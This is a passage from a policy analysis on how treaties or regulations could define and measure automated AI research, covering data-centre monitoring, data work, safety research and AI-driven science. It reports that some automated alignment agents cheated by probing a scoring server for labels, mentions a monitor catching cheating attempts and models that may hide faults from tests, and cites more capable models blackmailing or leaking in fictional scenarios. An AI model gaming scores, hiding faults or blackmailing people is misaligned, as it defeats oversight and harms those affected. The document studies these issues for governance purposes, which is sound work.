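The most informative evidence is where the outputs go, because answers for customers leave the data centre while training data ends up in a training run. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of all the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. An inspector can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector.

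The inspector need not check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.1%, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection, however much traffic there is. But the taps record only what enters and leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues say their design stops an operator from sending out the results of hidden work but does not directly prevent the work. If a developer generates data and trains on it in the same building, the data never passes a tap. Cankaya and colleagues plan to add taps on the cables inside.

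Inspectors could also work backwards from the training run. Under the MIRI draft, a developer that plans a run above 10^22 operations must first give inspectors supervised access to all the training data. If the rules also required a record of where each part came from, inspectors could trace synthetic text to the job that produced it. This seems more promising than classifying every inference job as it runs, because it covers only data used for training, though it would miss data that the developer generated and discarded.

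The records can come from declarations. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report internal inference separately from inference for customers. They also suggest using one classifier to label the jobs on a cluster and another to label agent and chat logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure hardware issue receipts for inference jobs. Inspectors could then add up the receipts and compare the total with the data centre's capacity. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its receipts covered only 6 million, the operator would have to account for the other 1.2 million.

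Inspectors can test a declaration by running part of the declared job again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets two conditions: the declared job must produce the claimed results, and it must be impractical to produce a convincing declaration without running the job. Scher and Thiergart add that both sides would need a data centre they trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". Reruns can expose a false record, but even a perfect rerun would show only what the chips computed, not what the answers were for. A model gives the same kind of answer to a question whether a customer or a training pipeline sent it.

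All of these methods need the developer's cooperation, which a state is unlikely to get if it declares a threshold without a treaty.

### A contractor, a game studio and a chat log

In the table, we assume that the list includes "data made or selected for training general-purpose models" and that the actor test covers the leading AI developers.

| Work | List test | Purpose test | Effect test | Actor test |
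|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor writes training tasks for AI developers | Yes | Yes | Probably, for large orders | No |
| A studio builds a simulator for a game | No | No | Yes, if agents later train in it | No |
| A model answers a customer | No | No | Only if the answer is later used | Yes |
| A developer selects old conversations for training | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

If the contractor employs 300 programmers to write tasks and graders, and then replaces most of them with AI agents, it automates a good deal of AI research while owning few chips and training no models. The simplest remedy is to count the work through the developer that buys it. The developer would report the tasks it bought along with those it made, and would require its suppliers to state how much of the work AI did. It would be responsible for the purchase even if the supplier were in a country outside the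 agreement.

The game studio finished its simulator for players in 2024, and in 2026 an AI developer licenses it to train agents. Under an effect test, the studio's work on the game would become AI research once the developer licensed it, two years after the work was finished. It makes more sense to count only what somebody adds for training, such as the tasks, the graders and the software that lets an agent control the game, along with the agent's attempts. The artwork and the physics code would stay out of scope, as would the studio's next game.

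Customer conversations are the hardest of these to classify, because an answer given as a service can later become training data. The developer may not know at the time whether it will use the answer for training. Counting every conversation that might become training data would bring nearly all customer use into scope, and OpenAI alone has around a billion users. It would also distort a share trigger that measured work by volume of text, because AI writes all the answers and their volume would far exceed that of all other work. If counting starts when the developer selects conversations for training, the filtering and grading are in scope but the original service is not. Inspectors would then need to see the selected logs, which raises a privacy problem that the contractor's tasks do not.

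### All data work, or only data for general-purpose models

An entry for all data work would be short and hard to evade, but it would also cover a hospital that labels X-rays, a bank that invents transactions to test its fraud detection, and a carmaker that simulates traffic, as Chan and colleagues' definition of AI R&D does. Under an activity trigger, it would have the same fault as an entry for "kernel optimisation", because *SynthRL* had presented an automated pipeline by 2025.

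Leaving out data work altogether creates a larger problem. Better data raises effective compute, as better algorithms do, and the loop above is one of the most direct ways AI contributes to its successor. If data work didn't count, a developer whose models wrote, attempted and graded all their own training tasks would look no more automated than one that still paid people to do it.

A middle option is to cover only data for training general-purpose models, and European law offers a partial precedent. The EU's AI Act sets additional duties for models whose training takes more than a certain amount of computation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the computation used to generate synthetic data toward that amount, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on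 the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. Developers may estimate the total, within a margin of 30%.

While the guidelines were in preparation, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that a synthetic dataset rarely ends up whole in the final training data and that isolating the computation used to generate the parts that do is technically infeasible. The Commission kept the requirement. The objection has some force for old datasets that several teams have mixed and filtered, but less for new ones, because a developer can label a job when it starts, and a rule that counts discarded samples does not require anyone to work out which parts survived.

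An automation threshold could use this method of working back from the model, but not all the exemptions. The Commission leaves out failed experiments in synthetic data because they add nothing to the finished model. A threshold would have to count them, because it concerns who does the research, and failed experiments are a normal part of research. It would also have to drop the exemption for public data, because publishing a dataset doesn't change whether people or machines made it.

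Limiting the scope to general-purpose models leaves some doubtful cases, such as chemistry problems that a company writes for a specialised model and later uses for a general one. The rule for the game studio would count selecting the problems for the general model, but not writing them. This loses some information, but it spares the hospital and the bank from reporting. Under a share trigger, the entry could cover all the data work behind a developer's general-purpose models, including bought tasks and failed attempts. Under an activity trigger, it would have to be much narrower and require that AI run the whole loop for a frontier model, including designing the graders and choosing what to train on next.

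## Alignment and safety research

Designing a grader is data work. If the grader rewards a model for admitting its mistakes, a developer would probably call the same job alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Safety research is broader and also covers preventing misuse, testing for dangerous abilities and building monitors that catch a model misbehaving. Many people who want an automation threshold also want more of this work, and counting it toward the threshold could discourage developers from doing it. Excluding it is risky too, because some of it makes models more capable.

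### The same experiments on the same chips

Suppose a researcher thinks that training a model on examples of polite disagreement will reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The researcher collects 2,000 such examples, trains one copy of the model on them and another on ordinary examples, and gives both copies a sycophancy test and some general tests. If the gain is real, the examples go into the next model's training. The project follows the usual cycle of idea, design, running and analysis. Chan and colleagues count safety research as AI R&D and describe it with the same stages as other AI R&D. In a scheduler's records, the project would look the same as an attempt to improve the model's algebra.

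Other safety research does not change the model. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a finished model, testers look for prompts that make it misbehave, and engineers write software that monitors it. Their findings can lead to a better model only if somebody uses them to train one.

The AI Futures Project, which writes AI scenarios and policy proposals, expects most research to mix safety and capability. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it predicts that regulators will find the two very difficult to separate, partly because companies know so much more about the work than regulators do.

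### Training on human feedback

The best-known overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed largely for alignment. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so the developer asks people to choose the better of two answers, many times over. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

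In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which it released later that year. It is less clear that human feedback made the models more capable in a narrow sense, since much of the gain came from bringing out abilities they already had, and scores on some standard tests fell slightly. Whether it did matters little for an automation threshold, because a model that reliably follows instructions can do research tasks that an erratic one with the same knowledge can't.

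*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for the overlap. People prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to satisfy them partly trains it to be intelligent.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Khoja, asked how far common safety benchmarks measure something separate from general ability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Hendrycks and Khoja later defended treating intelligence recursion as a red line.

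The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is a weighted sum of a model's results, with more weight on the benchmarks that best separate strong models from weak ones. It captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one reverses the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

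| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts, a task used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
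| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues also found that verbal arguments predicted the results poorly. Two measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) correlated with accuracy at 20.1% and 95.5%. The second figure is higher because that measure also rewards correct answers.

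A high correlation in these figures means that more capable models get better safety scores. It does not mean that safety research makes models more capable, which is what matters under an effect test. The study is relevant because a developer can raise many safety scores by doing ordinary capability research, and can then describe that research as safety work. Ren and colleagues observe that people often accept research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher published it. They write that some of these papers are "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like standard capability work.

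Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post introducing the study, questioned the study's method. One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which alone could produce a correlation. The same reader warned that someone could deliberately lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and benchmarks and do not establish a cause, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that making models larger won't solve.

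Later work suggests that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability depends heavily on which models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Scores for recognising harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with a standard knowledge test on the first nine models, but only 0.16 on 20. When Wang and colleagues instead measured accuracy on safe and unsafe records together, the correlation on the 20 models was 0.71. A treaty that exempted research on "safety benchmarks unrelated to capability" would therefore invite a dispute over which models and which score to use.

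Some problems seem to get worse as models improve, so a developer can't solve them just by building a stronger model. This is a good reason to treat research on them as separate. Wang and colleagues found that, among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary signs of the same pattern in several other benchmarks.

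### Nine agents and one alignment problem

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI could do alignment research itself. IFP cites the result as a "97% performance improvement" for the models, against 23% for two human researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the original account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the same two numbers, but neither is a percentage improvement in performance.

The experiment concerned a problem that may arise if people have to supervise AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Researchers imitate it by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples and makes many mistakes, and the researchers look for ways to make the student better than its teacher. Success is the fraction of the possible gain that the student achieves, or "performance gap recovered":

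PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means that the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, both small by current standards. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, each from a different starting suggestion. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared code and findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

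IFP describes the time budgets as similar, but they were similar only in calendar time. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working 12 hours a day for a week would have worked 168. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, and some cheated by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to find the right label. Others noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they found.

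The result carried over only partly to other tasks. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at code.

A test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced no significant gain. Anthropic says the test used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on a model that large. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the test poorly, and also think that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

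The two kinds of research are hard to tell apart by their methods. The agents tried filtering the data, training the student on its own predictions, combining several models and changing the order of the examples, all of which are standard techniques in core model research. A method that gets good performance out of bad labels might help people supervise a superintelligence, and it would also help a developer that can't afford good labels for medical or legal questions.

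### A second experiment and MIRI's doubts

In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude work on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, trained a model and tested it. The training closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on several public benchmarks, depending on the fault.

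The average on deception was 85%, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favors Claude because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, and Claude's best method beat the best human one by only 20%. This time the methods also worked on benchmarks Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

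Anthropic rejected any method that reduced the model's general abilities. It also published the software that runs the research loop, and someone who replaced the deception benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks would have most of a system that automates capability research.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that automated alignment research will be enough. Their draft treaty would halt AI progress for as long as alignment takes, possibly decades. Responding to the objection that a short pause might do because AI could finish the research quickly, they argue that the first AI systems able to do such research might not be good enough to solve the hardest problems, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need to know either that these systems were honestly trying to help or that they could get useful work out of systems that were not. Scher and colleagues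 consider both unlikely, and call relying on the plan "an irresponsible gamble".

Anthropic's researchers argue that alignment has too few people to pursue all its promising ideas, and that agents could take over the well-defined problems while people work on the vague ones. Wen and colleagues add that a general solution to the weak-teacher problem would help train agents for research that nobody can score automatically. The AI Futures Project, which also fears losing control of AI, thinks that time late in an acceleration would be especially valuable because smarter AI systems could then help with alignment.

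The 2026 results answer part of MIRI's case by showing that a weaker model can improve a stronger one's behaviour on existing tests, which was far from certain in 2025. They do not cover models that hide their faults from the tests. Chan and colleagues cite this problem as a reason automation might speed up safety research less than capability research. In the second experiment, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. Anthropic trusts that figure partly because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. It would be unwise to set the scope of a threshold by assuming either that automated alignment research will succeed or that it will fail.

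### Counting it

One position is that safety research belongs in scope because an AI that can do it can also do capability research. Anthropic's agents needed no skills specific to alignment. They read papers, wrote code, trained models and interpreted the results. If the threshold is meant to detect when a developer no longer needs human researchers, it makes little difference which problem the agents are working on.

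The four tests don't settle whether safety research counts as AI research. A purpose test depends on whether "improving" an AI system includes making it safer. An effect test would count training on human feedback and leave out most monitoring, but someone would first have to measure the effects. An actor test that named the leading developers would cover all the work of their safety teams but no university research. Drafters who want to count safety research would have to put it on a list.

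If safety research counts toward the same share as other AI research, a developer acting in bad faith could use it to stay below a share trigger. Suppose a developer does 200 units of core model research, 95% of it by AI. Adding five units of safety work done entirely by people would lower the AI share to 92.7%, below the agreed 93%. The developer could do this by hiring a few dozen people to write safety reports that nobody reads. Calculating a separate share for safety research would prevent this, because human safety work could no longer offset the automation of other research.

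A threshold triggered by automating a listed activity would punish developers acting in good faith. If "alignment research" were on the list, a rival could argue that Anthropic had crossed the threshold with an $18,000 experiment on two small models. A developer that wanted to avoid sanctions would keep people on its safety research and automate work on its commercial products instead.

### Exempting it

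IFP would encourage developers to automate safety research. Under its pacing proposal, a developer that crosses a threshold moves staff and chips to other uses, including safety research and running existing models for customers.

IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, write guidelines with companies and outside experts. The guidelines would set the thresholds, suggest how to divide resources between capability research and safety, and explain how to move researchers and chips without ruining the companies. IFP does not think current automation justifies such a shift, and expects that even a paced industry might advance faster than today's.

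If a threshold only triggers sanctions, the definition of AI research decides whether a developer has crossed it. Under IFP's proposal, the definition also decides whether the developer has a reason to stop or expand each later project, so classification has far more influence. IFP itself uses two definitions. It cites the alignment experiment as evidence that AI is getting better at AI research, but would treat more of the same work as a move away from risky automation.

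Suppose a developer is using 40,000 chips for automated capability research when it crosses the threshold, and moves all of them to safety research. Some of the results will still help capability. AI Futures Project, in its model of a similar rule, assumes that safety research contributes about a fifth as much to capability as the same amount of capability research would. On that assumption, the developer's capability research would fall to the equivalent of 8,000 chips.

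A developer acting in bad faith would rename the department and keep the same agents working on the same problems with the same 40,000 chips. It could call its work on reward models "alignment with human preferences" and its work on learning from unreliable labels "scalable oversight", the usual term for research on supervising AI systems that people can't fully check. Both descriptions would be accurate, so a rival could not accuse it of lying. Because the exemption would depend on the developer's own label, the threshold would restrain only developers that intended to slow down anyway.

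Moving chips to customer service could be abused in a similar way. A developer could sell an outside firm access to its models, and the firm could use them to generate training data and send it back. AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies that use this option from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations.

### Exempting it on conditions

The AI Futures Project's proposal avoids having to judge what counts as safety research. The US government would require each leading company to spend a minimum share of its computing power, perhaps 25%, on research whose code and results it publishes. Companies could withhold only what auditors agreed could stay secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used this share for capability research would fund the work alone, while its competitors would also benefit from the results. The minimum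 would start at about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if companies spent all of it on capability research, and would rise if the published research proved useful.

An automation threshold could use the same idea. Automated research would be exempt if the developer published it and would count if the developer kept it secret, regardless of which department did it. An inspector would then mainly have to check whether a job's results were public, which is much easier than determining whether the job was for safety.

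A dishonest developer could still abuse a conditional exemption. It could publish a method but leave out the detail that makes it work, or choose projects whose results are useful only with its own private data. Its researchers would also remember what they learned. Auditors with access to the original records could catch the missing detail, but would have more trouble with the other two problems. All three would benefit the developer much less than relabeling its research would under an unconditional exemption.

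Publication also has drawbacks for honest developers. AI Futures Project concedes that companies might keep their production code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the experiments less relevant to real models. Some safety findings, such as a reliable way to get weapons advice out of a model, are too dangerous to publish. Publication is also a problem between rival states because anything useful for capability would reach everyone, including countries outside the agreement.

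Inspection could cover the work that developers can't publish. Under Article IX of the MIRI draft, the United States and China could place auditors inside selected organisations, including those whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". The auditors could see what a project produces and who uses it. They would also see a rival's most valuable secrets, and a government might refuse to admit them for that reason alone.

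Auditors who question a company about its research may find that nobody there knows the answers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an OpenAI researcher who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and have the people responsible explain it without help from AI, as in the oral examination for a doctorate. If nobody can, work on it stops until somebody can. If a safety exemption required passing this audit, research that no human at the company understands would not qualify. The audit would not expose a researcher who knows that a "safety" project is making the next model smarter. To detect such projects, AI Futures Project suggests that auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using a project's findings in its leading models.

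An auditor might estimate how much a new safety method adds to capability by training the same model with and without it and comparing the two on capability tests. This estimate could miss important gains. Training on human feedback could have passed the check in 2022, because it mainly made models more useful without raising their test scores. The comparison would have to include practical work, such as running an experiment from a written description, and the developer should not choose the tests.

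Research that only examines or monitors a finished model needs none of these conditions. Its findings can raise capability only through further training, which already counts as core model research or data work. A test for deception could stay out of scope until somebody used it as a grader, just as a game simulator stays out until somebody adds tasks for training.

A developer would gain most from falsely labelling research on new training methods as safety research. Under a share trigger, research on new training methods should count whatever its aim, unless the developer publishes it or admits inspectors. A state that declares a threshold without a treaty would have no inspectors, so it could exempt only published work. Under an activity trigger, safety research needs no separate entry, because a developer whose agents can design the training of a frontier model has automated core model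 research, even if the agents' task was to make the model honest.

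## Automated science in other fields

Anthropic's alignment agents worked in much the same way as scientists in many other fields, so a definition of AI research has to deal with AI systems that work on proteins, mathematics or materials. People writing such a definition can easily confuse the subject being studied with the kind of system that studies it and what else that system can do.

| Researcher | Subject is AI | Subject is something else |
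|---|---|---|
| Specialised system | A program that tunes training settings | RFdiffusion, which generates protein shapes |
| General-purpose system | Claude agents doing alignment research | GPT-6.2 designing proteins |

Most definitions of AI research depend only on the subject being studied. CSET defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and sets aside AI's effects on fields such as materials science and drug discovery. A share trigger also depends on the subject, but the stricter activity trigger depends on the system doing the research. A system able to automate AI research sets off the activity trigger even if it is used only to study proteins.

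### Protein designs from a general-purpose model

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so biologists often want to design a small protein that binds to a chosen target. RFdiffusion, a specialised model from the University of Washington, starts with random positions in space and turns them step by step into a plausible protein shape. It learned to do this from known protein structures and has no other use.

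OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) described general-purpose models doing similar work by reasoning and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6 first proposed how a new protein might attach to a target called IL-7Rα, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids.

In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs in its laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 were for one target, IL-17A. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19%, though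 in a separate experiment.

In the second round, the models wrote new sequences for existing structures. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher than in the first round, but the task was easier because the models started from proteins that already worked.

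The general models did better in computer tests. On a benchmark for designing a protein around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. oaoage adds that the models were weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, and that some benchmark scores may partly reflect memorised answers.

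A rival that saw only the 35 successful proteins could not tell which kind of system had designed them, but the systems differ in what else they can do. RFdiffusion can't write a training script, whereas GPT-6.2 belongs to the same family as a model that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, analyses data in professional software and can find and exploit unknown security flaws. More direct evidence comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which found that an earlier OpenAI model excelled both at running protein-design workflows and at reproducing published biological AI tools. Reproducing an AI tool is machine-learning engineering, even when the tool is for biologists.

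Some models fall between specialised and general. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o and trained it mainly on proteins. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that performance improved predictably with model size and data, as it does for language models, so the team could experiment on small models first. The model is specialised, but developing it was ordinary machine-learning research. GPT-Rosalind is closer to a general model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* calls it both a "specialized model for life sciences research" and a "frontier reasoning model". An exemption for specialised scientific models would need to be based on tests of what a model can do outside its speciality rather than on its name.

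### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so finding a faster way to multiply matrices seems like AI research. The ordinary method needs about n^3 multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found that if you divide each matrix into four blocks, you can compute the product with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this division within each block reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any such method can approach.

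Decades of work lowered the best known exponent for multiplying matrices to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models lowered it to 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof, written by one of its models, that no method can do better, with the value of the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The proof shows that a better method could be used to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

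OpenAI's October proof established that a method existed without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed it. The basic step gets c + 2 products of polynomials out of only c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer inputs. For a given c, repeating the step often enough gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

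With c = 10 this is 2.367, which is better than the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

The widest layers of Meta's largest Llama 3 model use matrices with at least one side of 16,384. For two square matrices of that size, n^3 is about 4.4 trillion and n^2.25 is about 3 billion, more than a thousand times smaller. But the exponent describes only how the number of operations grows with n, and the new method also multiplies that number by a constant. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because that constant is enormous. Even if it were a million, the new method would need fewer operations only for matrices with more than 100 million rows. Storing one matrix of that size at two bytes per entry would take 250,000 H100 chips.

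The method therefore has no practical use at the sizes neural networks use. The November proof also gives engineers no reason to stop looking for faster methods. It shows that any method needs at least 1.5 billion multiplications or divisions at n = 16,384, about 2,900 times fewer than the ordinary method uses.

Simpler methods of the same type do help. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides for each matrix shape whether a Strassen-like method would save time. These methods do fewer multiplications but move more data in and out of memory, which can cancel the gain. On language-model workloads, the software was 7.6% to 17.9% faster than standard libraries. Ordinary engineering can produce similar speedups. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes using a language model and reinforcement learning to tune multiplication routines, which then ran 11.4% faster on average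 than Nvidia's auto-tuned library.

The 9/4 result is therefore not AI research today under an effect test. Its status under a purpose test is less clear, because OpenAI obtained the proof while testing its model. 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 research questions to evaluate its ability, and published 730 manuscripts. Designing that evaluation and using it to compare models is AI research, and a developer should count it. Counting the proofs too would bring most of mathematics into scope, since any open problem can serve as a test.

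### An automated scientist that studies machine learning

The best-documented system of this kind is The AI Scientist-v2, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI described in April 2025. It starts from a broad topic, proposes hypotheses and searches the literature to see whether they are new. It then writes and runs experiments, building on the versions that work best and fixing those that crash. Finally, it writes a paper, and a second model checks the charts.

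With the organisers' consent, Sakana submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that AI had written some submissions but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The paper tested a change to training meant to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways, and found that it didn't. Sakana's researchers had chosen which papers to submit. They also found citation errors, and judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

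Both the subject and the researcher suggest that this was AI research, but the work mattered little to frontier AI. It would meet a purpose test and a list test that covered machine-learning research in general, but would fail an effect test and an actor test that named the leading developers. Under an activity trigger, an entry for "automated machine-learning research" would let a rival argue that Japan had crossed the threshold with one negative result at a workshop. Like the entries for chip design and data work, this entry would have to require research on frontier models.

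Sakana presents the system as a step towards automating science in general. Its subject was machine learning because the system needs experiments that run entirely on a computer. A biologist has to grow cells or make proteins, as Onava did, while a machine-learning researcher can test an idea on the same kind of chips that run the AI. Systems built to automate science can therefore probably automate AI research earlier than most laboratory sciences.

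### How other sciences feed back into AI

Mathematics has the clearest record of improving AI, though the gains are modest and can take a long time. Strassen published his method for multiplying matrices more than half a century before FalconGEMM used similar methods to speed up language models. The delay can be much shorter. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaTensor found new ways to multiply small matrices, including one that multiplies a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 5 matrix with 47 multiplications instead of 60. Less than four years later, Zhu and colleagues had designed their software to support such schemes. An AI system's discoveries have thus added options for running other AI systems faster.

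Most of the evidence that neuroscience contributes to AI is old. In 1980 the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition network on studies of the visual cortex, and later image networks inherited its layered design. There seems to be no public example of automated neuroscience improving a frontier model, although a better understanding of how brains learn from so little data could be valuable.

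New materials can improve chips. Intel began selling processors with hafnium-based insulation in 2007, after years of research across the industry. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals, but no chipmaker appears to have used one in production. Even if a material succeeded, delays in chip manufacturing would give rivals time to respond.

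Training on scientific tasks is the fastest route because it needs no discovery. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely on problems in mathematics, programming and science whose answers a program could check, and its reasoning improved greatly. How far such gains carry over to other subjects depends on the training method. Later in 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models trained on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning tended to help in other subjects, while training on worked solutions often did not. The OpenAI protein results mainly show that general models can do biology, so they are not evidence that learning biology makes a model better at anything else.

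Under the rule for data work, a chemist's experiment is out of scope, but turning it into a training task for a general-purpose model counts as AI research. If OpenAI selected its 730 manuscripts to train its next model, that work would also count.

Work in other fields might also count as AI research if it produces tools for AI models. CSET includes "creating new tools for AI models to use" in AI R&D. In OpenAI's first protein experiment, specialised models completed and filtered the general model's designs. A biologist who improves one of these specialised models improves what the general model can achieve with it, and so might be doing AI research under CSET's definition. A narrower rule would count only tools that help with AI development, such as debuggers for training code.

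### Judging relevance in advance

The usual way to keep other sciences out of scope is to exempt applied research that doesn't advance general capability, as the MIRI draft does. Someone must then decide what a project will advance before anyone knows its results. The researchers know most about the project but have a stake in the answer. Government reviewers are more independent, but they would have struggled to rule on 4,000 mathematics questions, or to predict in 2017 how widely the transformer would be used beyond translation.

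Even a finished result can be hard to judge. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the matrix proof contained a second important result, which OpenAI had not noticed and two outside mathematicians spotted after publication. While proving the main theorem, the model had also proved a new lower limit on the size of circuits that check whether all the items in a list are different. A developer could similarly overlook a technique that would make training cheaper.

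Predicted relevance to AI is therefore a poor test, but a threshold doesn't require one. Under a ban, the discovery itself matters because others might use it to build something dangerous. A threshold concerns who does AI research, and a chemistry result that later proves useful for training doesn't change who was doing AI research when the chemists found it. Drafters could exempt projects based on their subject at the start, and begin counting when a developer adapts the result for a general-purpose model or its training.

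Under a share trigger, counting the original work retroactively could push a developer over the threshold without any further automation. Suppose AI does 184 of a developer's 200 units of core model research, a share of 92%, and also does 40 units of mathematics, which is outside the scope. A year later, an engineer finds that one of the theorems speeds up training. Counting the mathematics would raise the earlier year's share to 224 / 240, or 93.3%, which would cross a threshold of 93%.

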